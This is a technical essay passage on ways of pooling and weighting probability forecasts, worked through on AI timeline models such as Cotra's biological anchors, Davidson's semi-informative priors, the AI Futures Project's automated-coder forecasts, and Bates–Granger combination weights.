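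Epoch's judgment-based forecasts share much of their information, as several drew on bio anchors, so there is little reason to extremize them. Extremizing is also a problem for timelines because pushing probabilities away from 50% steepens the whole curve around its median. Raising the geometric mean of odds for Epoch's five models to the power of 1.5 would cut the chance of arrival by 2050 from 24% to 15% but leave the 2100 figure almost unchanged. The forecasters' shared information is no reason to think the early probabilities in particular were too high. Wang and colleagues also report a 2022 result that extremizing is not always appropriate even for ordinary yes-or-no questions.

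Lichtendahl and colleagues argued for **quantile averaging** in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013). With equal weights, averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but it is always sharper, with a lower variance. They supported the rule with forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists.

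In the example with means of 2040 and 2060, quantile averaging gives a single bell curve with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 5 years. The logarithmic pool, applied to the two density curves, gives the same result. The pooled curve puts a 68% chance on the years from 2045 to 2055, although each original forecaster gave those years only 16%. If the second forecaster's mean had been 2160 instead of 2060, the pooled standard deviation would still be 5 years.

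Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, objects that when quantiles are averaged, the uncertainty of the result does not depend on how far apart the forecasts are. The middle is a sensible estimate when forecasters are making noisy estimates of one quantity, such as the weight of an ox at a fair. But if they hold rival theories of how a technology develops, the middle may fall where neither theory expects the answer.

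Exterior trimming and the median both limit the influence of extreme forecasts. Exterior trimming removes the forecasts with the earliest and latest means before averaging, which reduces the spread. The median takes the middle probability. Interior trimming removes the moderate forecasts instead, which increases the spread. These rules are useful when there are many forecasts of similar quality. With only five, trimming discards two of them, possibly including the best.

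### How the score points to a pool

The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools is connected to the scoring rule used. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) showed in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that each proper scoring rule has a matching pool. The quadratic (Brier) score matches the linear pool, and the logarithmic score matches the logarithmic pool.

The matching pool's score improves on the weighted average of the sources' scores by the same amount whatever happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. That average is the score one would expect from picking a source at random in proportion to the weights.

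Neyman and Roughgarden use an example in which three equally trusted weather models put the chance that a hurricane hits Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is 31%. Their improvements over the average model, with positive numbers better, work out as follows:

| | Linear pool, 35% | Logarithmic pool, 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score, if it hits | 0.30 | 0.17 |
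| Logarithmic score, if it misses | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, if it hits | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| Brier score, if it misses | 0.065 | 0.094 |

The logarithmic pool guarantees more than the linear pool under the logarithmic score (0.17 versus 0.10), but almost nothing under the Brier score, where the linear pool guarantees 0.065.

The choice therefore depends partly on which errors matter. Someone planning for an early arrival may well care about the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance, which would favour the logarithmic score and the logarithmic pool. But that pool's guarantee is relative to the average source. The floor given earlier, ln(1/wᵢ), is relative to the best source, and only the linear pool has it. If one of the sources may be badly wrong, the comparison with the best source seems more relevant.

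### A test on real questions

The best rule depends on how overconfident real experts are and how much information they share, so theory alone can't identify it. Cooke compared pooling rules on 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields to which the researchers knew the true answers. The experts gave ranges, so Cooke could check whether the true values fell inside them as often as they should.

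The check is a statistical test of the hypothesis that the forecasts are calibrated. Only 140 of the 530 experts, or 26%, passed at the usual 5% level. Then Cooke tested the pooled forecasts:

| | Equal-weight linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Studies failing at the 5% level | 2 of 49 | 28 of 49 |
| Studies failing at the 0.1% level | 1 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| Average informativeness | 0.49 | 1.03 |
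| Average of accuracy × informativeness | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Quantile averaging scored about twice as high as the linear pool on informativeness, which measures how concentrated a forecast is, but its ranges were too narrow. In one study with six experts and 20 questions, the linear pool passed the calibration test with a p-value of 0.88, while quantile averaging failed with a p-value of about two in ten billion.

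The two rules are closer in the last row, where they nearly tie on average. This row shows Cooke's combined score, which is each study's p-value multiplied by its informativeness. Quantile averaging did extremely well in a few studies, including one on food and Brexit, where it scored 0.89 and the linear pool scored 0.03. The first two rows matter more for someone who mainly wants to avoid false confidence.

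These results support the earlier explanation of the linear pool's success, since three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test and the pool's extra spread compensated for this. But the questions were about quantities that the researchers could look up or would soon know, not about the arrival of new technologies decades away. Cooke's comparison also leaves out the geometric mean of odds and extremizing, so it doesn't show whether Epoch chose a good rule for its judgment-based forecasts.

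More elaborate rules don't necessarily perform better. Wang and colleagues cite weather-forecasting case studies that found no substantial difference in performance between the linear pool and the nonlinear pools designed to improve on it.

### Epoch's five models under each rule

Applied to Epoch's printed probabilities for 2050, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Staff weights | Equal weights |
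|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 29% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 16% |
| Logarithmic pool over four periods | 26% | 18% |
| Trimmed average | 11% | 15% |
| Median | 25% to 47% | 11% |

The second and third rows are both logarithmic pools. The second, the geometric mean of odds, treats "by 2050" as a yes-or-no question. The third pools the probabilities of four periods (up to 2030, 2030 to 2050, 2050 to 2100, and later), rescales them and adds the first two. Dividing time more finely would change the answer again, and the limit of finer division is pooling full density curves. The two rows differ by only two points because none of the five models gives any of these periods a probability near zero.

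The trimmed average drops the earliest forecast (bio anchors) and the latest (the insights-based model). With staff weights, this discards half of the total weight, which defeats the purpose of asking the staff. The weighted median has no single value here. Bio anchors has a weight of exactly 0.50 and the other four models have the other 0.50, so every value between 25% and 47% is a median. Raising or lowering the weight on bio anchors by 0.01 would move the median to one end of that range or the other.

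Quantile averaging takes the dates at which each forecast reaches a given probability and averages them. The average 10% date is 2038, compared with 2032 for Epoch's linear pool. The average median can't be calculated exactly, because Epoch listed three of the medians only as "after 2100" or "after 3000". Using 2100 and 3000 for these gives a lower limit of 2101, which is already later than the linear pool's median of 2089. The true average is probably much later, because the semi-informative priors forecast, which has 28% of the weight, gives only a 20% chance of arrival by 2100.

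The linear pool seems the best rule for these models. Bio anchors and the outside-view models disagree about how AI progress works, which is close to the case the total-probability argument describes. Averaging their dates would produce a forecast that fits neither theory. Brain emulation is the exception and belongs in a combined forecast with bio anchors.

### Updating the weights as years pass

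If the weights are probabilities that each model is right, they should change when something happens that the models considered more or less likely. Each year without the milestone is evidence against the models that expected it early. By Bayes' theorem, if nothing has arrived by year T, the new weight of model i is

wᵢ(1 − Fᵢ(T)) / Σwⱼ(1 − Fⱼ(T)).

Each model's new weight is its old weight times its probability of no arrival, divided by the sum of these products across all the models. For bio anchors in 2050, the product is 0.50 × 0.53 = 0.265. The five products add up to 0.7115, so the new weight is 0.265 / 0.7115, or about 0.37.

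| Model | Starting weight | None by 2030 | None by 2050 | None by 2100 | Arrival in 2030–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

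The weights change slowly. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the weight on bio anchors falls by only a hundredth, because bio anchors gave just an 8% probability to an arrival by then. An arrival between 2030 and 2050 would be far stronger evidence and would raise that weight to 0.87, but by then the forecast would no longer be needed. The last column multiplies each weight by the probability the model gave to an arrival in that period.

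If transformative AI has not arrived by 2050, keeping the old weights would contradict the original pool. Each model then has a new probability of arrival by 2100, which for bio anchors is (78 − 47) / 53, or 58%. Pooling the new probabilities with the updated weights gives 31%, the same figure the original pooled curve implies if nothing arrives by 2050. The old weights would give 37%. Updating the weights therefore involves no new opinion about the models.

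The logarithmic pool needs no change of weights, at least when applied to periods. Pooling the four periods and then ruling out the first two gives a 32% chance of arrival by 2100, and so does ruling them out in each model first. But taking the geometric mean of odds for cumulative probabilities gives 35% in one order and 32% in the other, so a forecaster who adopts logarithmic pooling because it is "Bayesian" should check which version they are using.

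The update also assumes that one of the models is right. Wang and colleagues note that, as evidence accumulates, Bayesian updating moves almost all of the weight to a single model, even if all of them are wrong. In Epoch's case, a century without transformative AI would favour semi-informative priors but be just as compatible with some obstacle that none of the five models includes.

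## Weights inside a single model: biological anchors and the AI Futures model

Bio anchors has half the weight in Epoch's pool of models, and it is itself a weighted pool. Ajeya Cotra combined six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and gave the one she thought most likely a weight of 30%. That hypothesis therefore had 15% of the weight in Epoch's pool, five times as much as the insights-based model, although Epoch never asked its staff about the hypothesis.

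### Cotra's six anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single AI model with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She split this into how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for it. She measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

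The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate the first quantity. But there are several ways to count the computation that went into "training" a brain. The medians below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, and the weights from Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 blog review. (Epoch's summary has the weights for the short and long horizons the other way round.)

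| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of data at a time | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, learning from hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
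| Long horizon | The same network, learning from weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

A horizon in this table is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra called it one of the largest uncertainties in her report.

Some of the estimates are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and by 10⁵ operations per second per animal, as if every animal were a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the median above a direct count of the brain's operations, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

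The weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Epoch's staff pool has no such reserve.

### From computation to dates

Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

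In a simplified version of the calculation, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. By 2025 the price has halved twice, so a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms have also become four times as efficient, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. From then on, the three trends together multiply the affordable amount by about 2.5 each year. It passes the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ in about 2027 and the genome anchor's 10³³ in about 2040.

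Each anchor is a probability distribution, not a single number, so the full calculation is

P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(anchor i's requirement is at most what a developer can afford in year t).

This is a linear pool. It gave Cotra a median of 2052, which Epoch used and she rounded to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative inputs gave a median of 2090 and a 2% chance of arrival by 2036, while her aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040 and a 45% chance.

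Astral Codex Ten tried other inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. Together, new weights, a spending limit of 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, slower economic growth, slower falls in chip prices and faster progress in algorithms moved the median only to about 2065. This small shift doesn't show that the forecast is robust, because faster algorithms bring the date forward and most of the other changes push it back, so they partly cancelled out.

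The blog also noted that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, which is odd because the raw estimates of computation span seventeen orders of magnitude. Either several methods were right, or something they shared made them agree.

### The error that all six anchors shared

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* returned to the question and attributed the forecast's error mainly to the speed of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but more recent estimates are about 200%. Her projections of spending and chip prices were close. With faster algorithmic progress and longer training runs, which she had left out, effective compute (computation adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) has been growing about 10.7-fold a year.

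In the simplified sum, replacing 2.5 with 10.7 from 2025 onwards brings the genome anchor forward from about 2040 to about 2031, and every other anchor that had not already been reached moves forward too. Putting much more weight on the lifetime anchor could have produced an earlier date, but no choice of weights could have corrected the projection itself, because all six anchors relied on it.

Cotra acknowledged this weakness herself in 2020, writing that she had spent less time thinking about algorithmic progress than about any of the model's other three main components. When she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the estimates as "very much in flux". By 2022 her personal median had moved to 2040. As Epoch AI describes the change, she had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would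 reach it.

One reader of the draft thought that people should stop averaging Cotra's dates with those of other models. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for instance, can express that disagreement inside the framework by raising the training requirement and slowing its decline. This has the advantage of forcing people to say which input they dispute. It works less well for someone who doubts the framework as a whole, because they can only enlarge the 10% reserve, which doesn't indicate when the technology would arrive instead.

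### Davidson's weights, which move by themselves

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors (2021) also pool several hypotheses, but a formula changes the weights as the years pass. Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes.

The rule gives the very first trial a 50% chance, which is absurd for AI research in 1956, when the field is generally taken to have begun. A more general version lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability p, and the chance after n failures becomes

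1 / (n + 1/p).

Nobody knows the right p, so Davidson considered a family of such rules. The forecaster puts a weight on each and updates the weights with every failure. The three rules below are invented to show the effect, with equal weights at the start and one trial a year for the 64 years from 1956 to 2019:

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of success by 2036 |
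|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 33% | 1% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 39% | 9% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 33% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Pool | | | | 4.6% |

With the original equal weights, the pooled chance by 2036 would have been 10%, more than twice as high. The failures have reduced the weight on Laplace's rule to almost nothing, but they have barely changed the relative weights of the other two, because both implied a long wait. Six decades without success are good evidence against great optimism in 1956, but they don't help much in judging whether the remaining wait is thirty years or three hundred.

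Davidson's own central result was an 8% chance by 2036. It depends on the starting date, p and what counts as a trial. If a trial is a year of one researcher's work instead of a calendar year, and the number of researchers keeps growing, each year contains more trials than the last and the forecast moves earlier.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, uses a structure much like Cotra's. Several anchors provide estimates of the effective compute a milestone requires, and a shared calculation converts that requirement into a date. The milestone is the automated coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

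The original model had only one anchor, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it as the length of coding tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The forecaster extrapolates that length to the level they think an automated coder needs. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and Daniel Kokotajlo cut the length he thought necessary from three years of human work to one. At a constant doubling time, that change alone shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months.

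Whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the one before matters far more, because if it does, the horizon reaches any level much sooner. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter for this could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and uses the speed-up that AI gives to researchers instead of the time horizon.

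In August, the AI Futures Project added two anchors:

- Coding speed-up, or uplift, is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The model's requirement follows from the present speed-up and how quickly it is growing.
- Revenue is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The team fitted it as an exponential function of a capability index published by Epoch AI, on which 15 more points have so far meant ten times the revenue. They then guessed how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. They took 5 to 7 times a year as their median for current growth, because they expected the tenfold annual growth at the AI company Anthropic to slow down.

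Each author weights the three anchors, and the model combines the resulting forecasts in a linear pool. The authors put the most weight on speed-up.

### Working the speed-up anchor by hand

The team also published a version of the speed-up anchor with only three parameters. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because a speed-up of 1x means that AI adds nothing.

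Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x now, 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The speed-up minus 1 is what doubles, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which from August 2026 gives May 2028.

All three inputs are partly guesses. For the present speed-up, a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 averaged 4x. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

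| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated coder at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |

The 32x comes from the median case of the full model. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because the full model leaves out the option of having AI do a coding task less efficiently than a human would.

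The 3.5-month doubling time comes from two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, in which the speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x. If those figures are taken literally, the speed-up minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time because the newer model was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they are not quite the same measurement. Small errors in the first figure also change the result a lot. If it had been 1.5x, the literal doubling time would have been 2.7 months.

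The AI Futures Project favours this anchor for two reasons. The speed-up an automated coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon or revenue it would correspond to, and the growth of the speed-up looks closer to exponential than that of the time horizon. The table supports the first reason, since raising the target from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months. But the speed-up is harder to measure than the time horizon, as the project acknowledges, and the two estimates of its present value in the table, 1.2x and 4x, lead to dates 20 months apart.

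### Does agreement among the anchors justify confidence?

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three anchors gave nearly the same date, so his weights hardly matter. Similarly, moving weight among Epoch's judgment-based forecasts hardly changed the pooled forecast. Kokotajlo also took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

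This point has some merit. The team did not try many anchors and keep the ones that agreed. In the April discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter named speed-up and revenue as the obvious additions, months before the model included either.

Kokotajlo's word "independently" is too strong for the three results, though. The anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute required for an automated coder. They share the same projections of compute and algorithmic progress, and the same assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development. If effective compute grows faster than the model projects, all three dates are too late. One unusually good AI model also moves all three series, because it lengthens the time horizon, speeds up engineers and brings in revenue.

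One person also chose all the parameters. The AI Futures Project concedes that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards estimates that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, although Eli Lifland looked at the simple speed-up model's results before setting his parameters for that anchor. Kokotajlo's median in April was already mid-2028. Someone with that expectation who has to guess how much revenue an automated coder implies will find some answers more natural than others, even without calculating the date each one implies.

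Kokotajlo's extra confidence is a mild form of extremizing, so how far it is justified depends on how much separate information the anchors contain. Their agreement makes it less likely that any one of them contains a large error of its own, such as a badly wrong revenue target. But it is almost no evidence against errors in the parts they share, and bio anchors went wrong in a shared part.

### What each author changed afterwards

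The pooled curve was not the final forecast. Each author adjusted it by judgment, which produced these dates for the automated coder in August 2026:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo stayed closest to the model. Besides adding the extra confidence, he moved the date one month earlier, because progress at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. His median is about half a year earlier than the May 2028 date from the simple sum, mainly because in the full model the speed-up grows faster than exponentially near the milestone and AI accelerates its own development.

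Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for the possibility that data will run short. He had done the same with the team's previous model, which put a slightly stronger milestone in December 2028. By August he thought his own forecast of 2030 looked more accurate.

Brendan Halstead found the model overconfident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. The result is close to a linear pool that gives 86% to 89% of the weight to the model and the rest to a scenario with no automated coder before 2035. Halstead in effect set aside some probability for the model being wrong, as Cotra had done from the start.

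The three medians span 26 months and the 90% dates span 40 years, even though all three authors used the same model. For Kokotajlo, at least, the choice of anchor makes much less difference than the choice of author. Averaging the three authors' forecasts with equal weights would give about a two-thirds chance by January 2030. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they need to be adjusted for a possible deliberate slowdown before they are pooled with an unconditional forecast.

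### The November revision

In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Kokotajlo's August parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

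The team switched its main forecast to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
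| Extrapolating self-reported labour speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures model, filtered to match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The team kept only the simulated futures in which the acceleration matched the new estimate. This is the same operation as Davidson's, but applied to random parameter settings instead of update rules. When the team also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth between the two points was slower than in most of the futures that had passed the first filter.

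However, when an observation had less than a 4% probability under the model, it is at least as reasonable to suspect the model itself. The team looked for structural mistakes but reached no strong conclusions. The observation was also uncertain, since METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030, so the caution he added in August had moved his forecast away from what the new evidence suggests. Others updated less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November commentary, TheZvi puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that many people now revising their forecasts should have done so months earlier, based on what the AI companies had already said about their own pace.

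## Do weights learned from past accuracy beat equal weights?

Ajeya Cotra, Epoch's staff and the AI Futures Project all chose their weights by judgment. An alternative is to weight each source by its past accuracy. Economists and statisticians have tried this since the 1960s, but the plain average has been surprisingly hard to beat.

### Bates and Granger's formula

In 1963 the statistician Barnard compared two methods of forecasting how many miles the world's airline passengers would fly each month. One was a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors. The other was exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones. Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* that the simple average of the two forecasts had a smaller error variance than either. Granger (2001) called it an "obvious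 extension" to ask whether a weighted average would do better still.

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, weighted two forecasting methods using their past errors on airline passenger data, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast. They noted that most people with two forecasts keep the better one and discard the other, which they thought unwise because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some independent information.

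Their forecasts were single numbers, not probability curves, but the Brier score is also a squared error, so similar reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose the two forecasts' errors average zero and have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. With weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the variance of the combined error is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the first forecast:

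w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the variances are 1 and 2 and the errors are uncorrelated, w = 2/3. If the correlation is 0.7, then ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.7 × √2 ≈ 0.99 and w = 1.01/1.02, or about 0.99. The second forecast's weight falls from a third to about a hundredth, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

| Correlation | Best weights | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Error variance, equal weights |
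|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 and −0.60 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.39 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the best combination is no better than the first forecast alone, which has a variance of 1. At 0.9, the second forecast gets a negative weight. Its errors are much the same as the first's, only larger, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the shared error. A linear pool of probabilities cannot safely use negative weights, because they can produce negative probabilities.

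Correlation also limits what a larger pool can achieve. For N equally accurate sources with error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the average has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If five sources each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, their equally weighted average has error variance 0.76σ². Adding more such sources cannot bring it below 0.7σ². The errors of the six anchors in Cotra's model were also correlated, since all six relied on the same projection of algorithmic progress.

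### Two trends and a misleading record

Another example from the 1969 paper is closer to technology forecasting, because both methods are trend extrapolations. The series is an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector. One method fits a straight line to the data up to each year and reads off the next year, and the other does the same with an exponential curve. Clements gives the errors for 1950 to 1965. The exponential trend's squared errors add up to 84.4 and the linear trend's to 263.3, yet a combination with 16% of the weight on the linear trend gets 78.8. In the middle years the exponential trend forecast too much and the linear trend tended to forecast too little, so their errors partly cancelled. (Correcting the exponential trend for its own average past error works slightly better than combining, at 77.0.)

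However, nobody could have chosen the 16% in advance, since it comes from the complete record. The yearly errors make it possible to work out what a forecaster would have done at the end of 1957. Until then the linear trend had been the more accurate of the two, and the Bates–Granger formula gives it 93% of the weight. Output then pulled away from the straight line. These are the sums of squared errors for the next eight years:

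| Forecast | Weight on linear trend | Squared errors, 1958–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend alone | 0% | 52 |
| Bates–Granger weights, refitted every year | 20–110% | 83 |
| Equal weights | 50% | 89 |
| Weights inverse to squared errors, 1950–57 | 65% | 122 |
| Bates–Granger weights from 1950–57 | 93% | 214 |
| Linear trend alone | 100% | 243 |

Equal weights beat both sets of weights that used only the first eight years. Refitting the weights every year would have done slightly better than equal weights, because the straight line fell further behind with each new outcome. But refitting requires outcomes, and someone forecasting thirty years ahead in 1957 would have had to wait until 1987 for the first one.

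### The combination puzzle

Weights that should be better in theory often do worse in practice than a plain average, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition, which covered 1,001 series, the simple average beat the individual methods. In the fourth, according to Wang and colleagues, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. They also cite a 2013 comparison on growth and unemployment forecasts, in which few weighting schemes beat the average. Commercial forecasters had also noticed that averaging works well. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) mentions Robert Eggert of Blue Chip Economic Enterprises, who had published consensus forecasts of the US economy since 1976 and had a reputation for being among the most accurate.

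Much of the explanation is that a forecaster has to estimate the weights, and the estimates have errors of their own. The Bates–Granger weights are the coefficients of a regression, in which one forecast's errors are explained by their differences from the other forecasts' errors. With N sources there are N − 1 coefficients to estimate. If the errors are normally distributed and independent over time, with an average of zero, standard regression theory gives the cost of estimating them from T settled forecasts. Compared with knowing the best weights, the expected squared error rises by a fraction

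(N − 1) / (T − N).

| Settled forecasts | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 27% | 90% |
| 50 | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Equal weights have no estimation error, but they waste information if some sources are better than others. If two sources have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 2, equal weights give a combined error variance of 0.75, which is 12.5% higher than the 0.67 from the best weights. Weights learned from ten settled forecasts are also 12.5% above the best, so they beat equal weights only when there are more than ten. If the variances are 1 and 1.2, equal weights are just 0.8% above the best, and it takes more than 122 settled forecasts for learned weights to do better.

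The second case seems to be common. Wallis (2011) writes in *Combining Forecasts* that competing forecasts often have similar variances, and that imposing equal weights may then be more efficient than estimating the weights.

It also helps to simplify the weights by ignoring correlations and making each weight inversely proportional to the source's squared error. This requires only one variance per source, so ten sources need ten numbers, compared with 55 for a full table of variances and correlations. Wang and colleagues report that Bates and Granger suggested this method, and that two large follow-up studies found it more successful than trying to account for correlations. The table of best weights above shows the harm in ignoring a known correlation, but in practice people don't know the correlation, and a bad estimate can do more harm than leaving it out.

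The formula also assumes that the sources will be as accurate in the future as they were in the past. That assumption failed in the output example, and a longer record of the same quiet years would not have helped.

### What no set of weights can fix

Shared information causes a separate problem. Wallis considers forecasters who all see the same public information and each have one private piece. Suppose there are ten forecasters, and a forecast based on the public information alone, or on any one private piece alone, would have an error variance of 1. Each forecaster sensibly gives half the weight to the public information and half to the private piece, which reduces the variance to 0.5. Averaging all ten forecasts reduces it to 0.275, but someone who had all the information could reduce it to 1/11, or about 0.09.

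The average does badly because half of it comes from the public information, which is only one of eleven equally good pieces. Any other weights that add up to one leave that share at half, because every forecaster gave the public information the same weight. Subtracting some of the public forecast corrects this. In this example, 1.82 times the average minus 0.82 times the public forecast gives the best possible result. Wallis reports that Crowe tried something similar with economic growth forecasts for 38 countries, which could have reduced the typical error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5%.

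Epoch's judgment-based forecasts had a similar structure, because several of the forecasters had read the same models. But nobody knows how much of Samotsvety's or Metaculus's forecast came from bio anchors or, therefore, how much of bio anchors to subtract.

### Shrinking the weights

Learned and equal weights are the two ends of a scale. A simple compromise is

wᵢ = (1 − s) × (learned weight) + s/N,

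where s is the amount of shrinkage, between 0 and 1. In the output example, shrinking the 93% weight halfway to equality gives 71%, and reduces the squared errors for 1958–65 from 214 to 141. That is still worse than equal weights, but much better than trusting the record completely. The shorter the record, the larger s should be.

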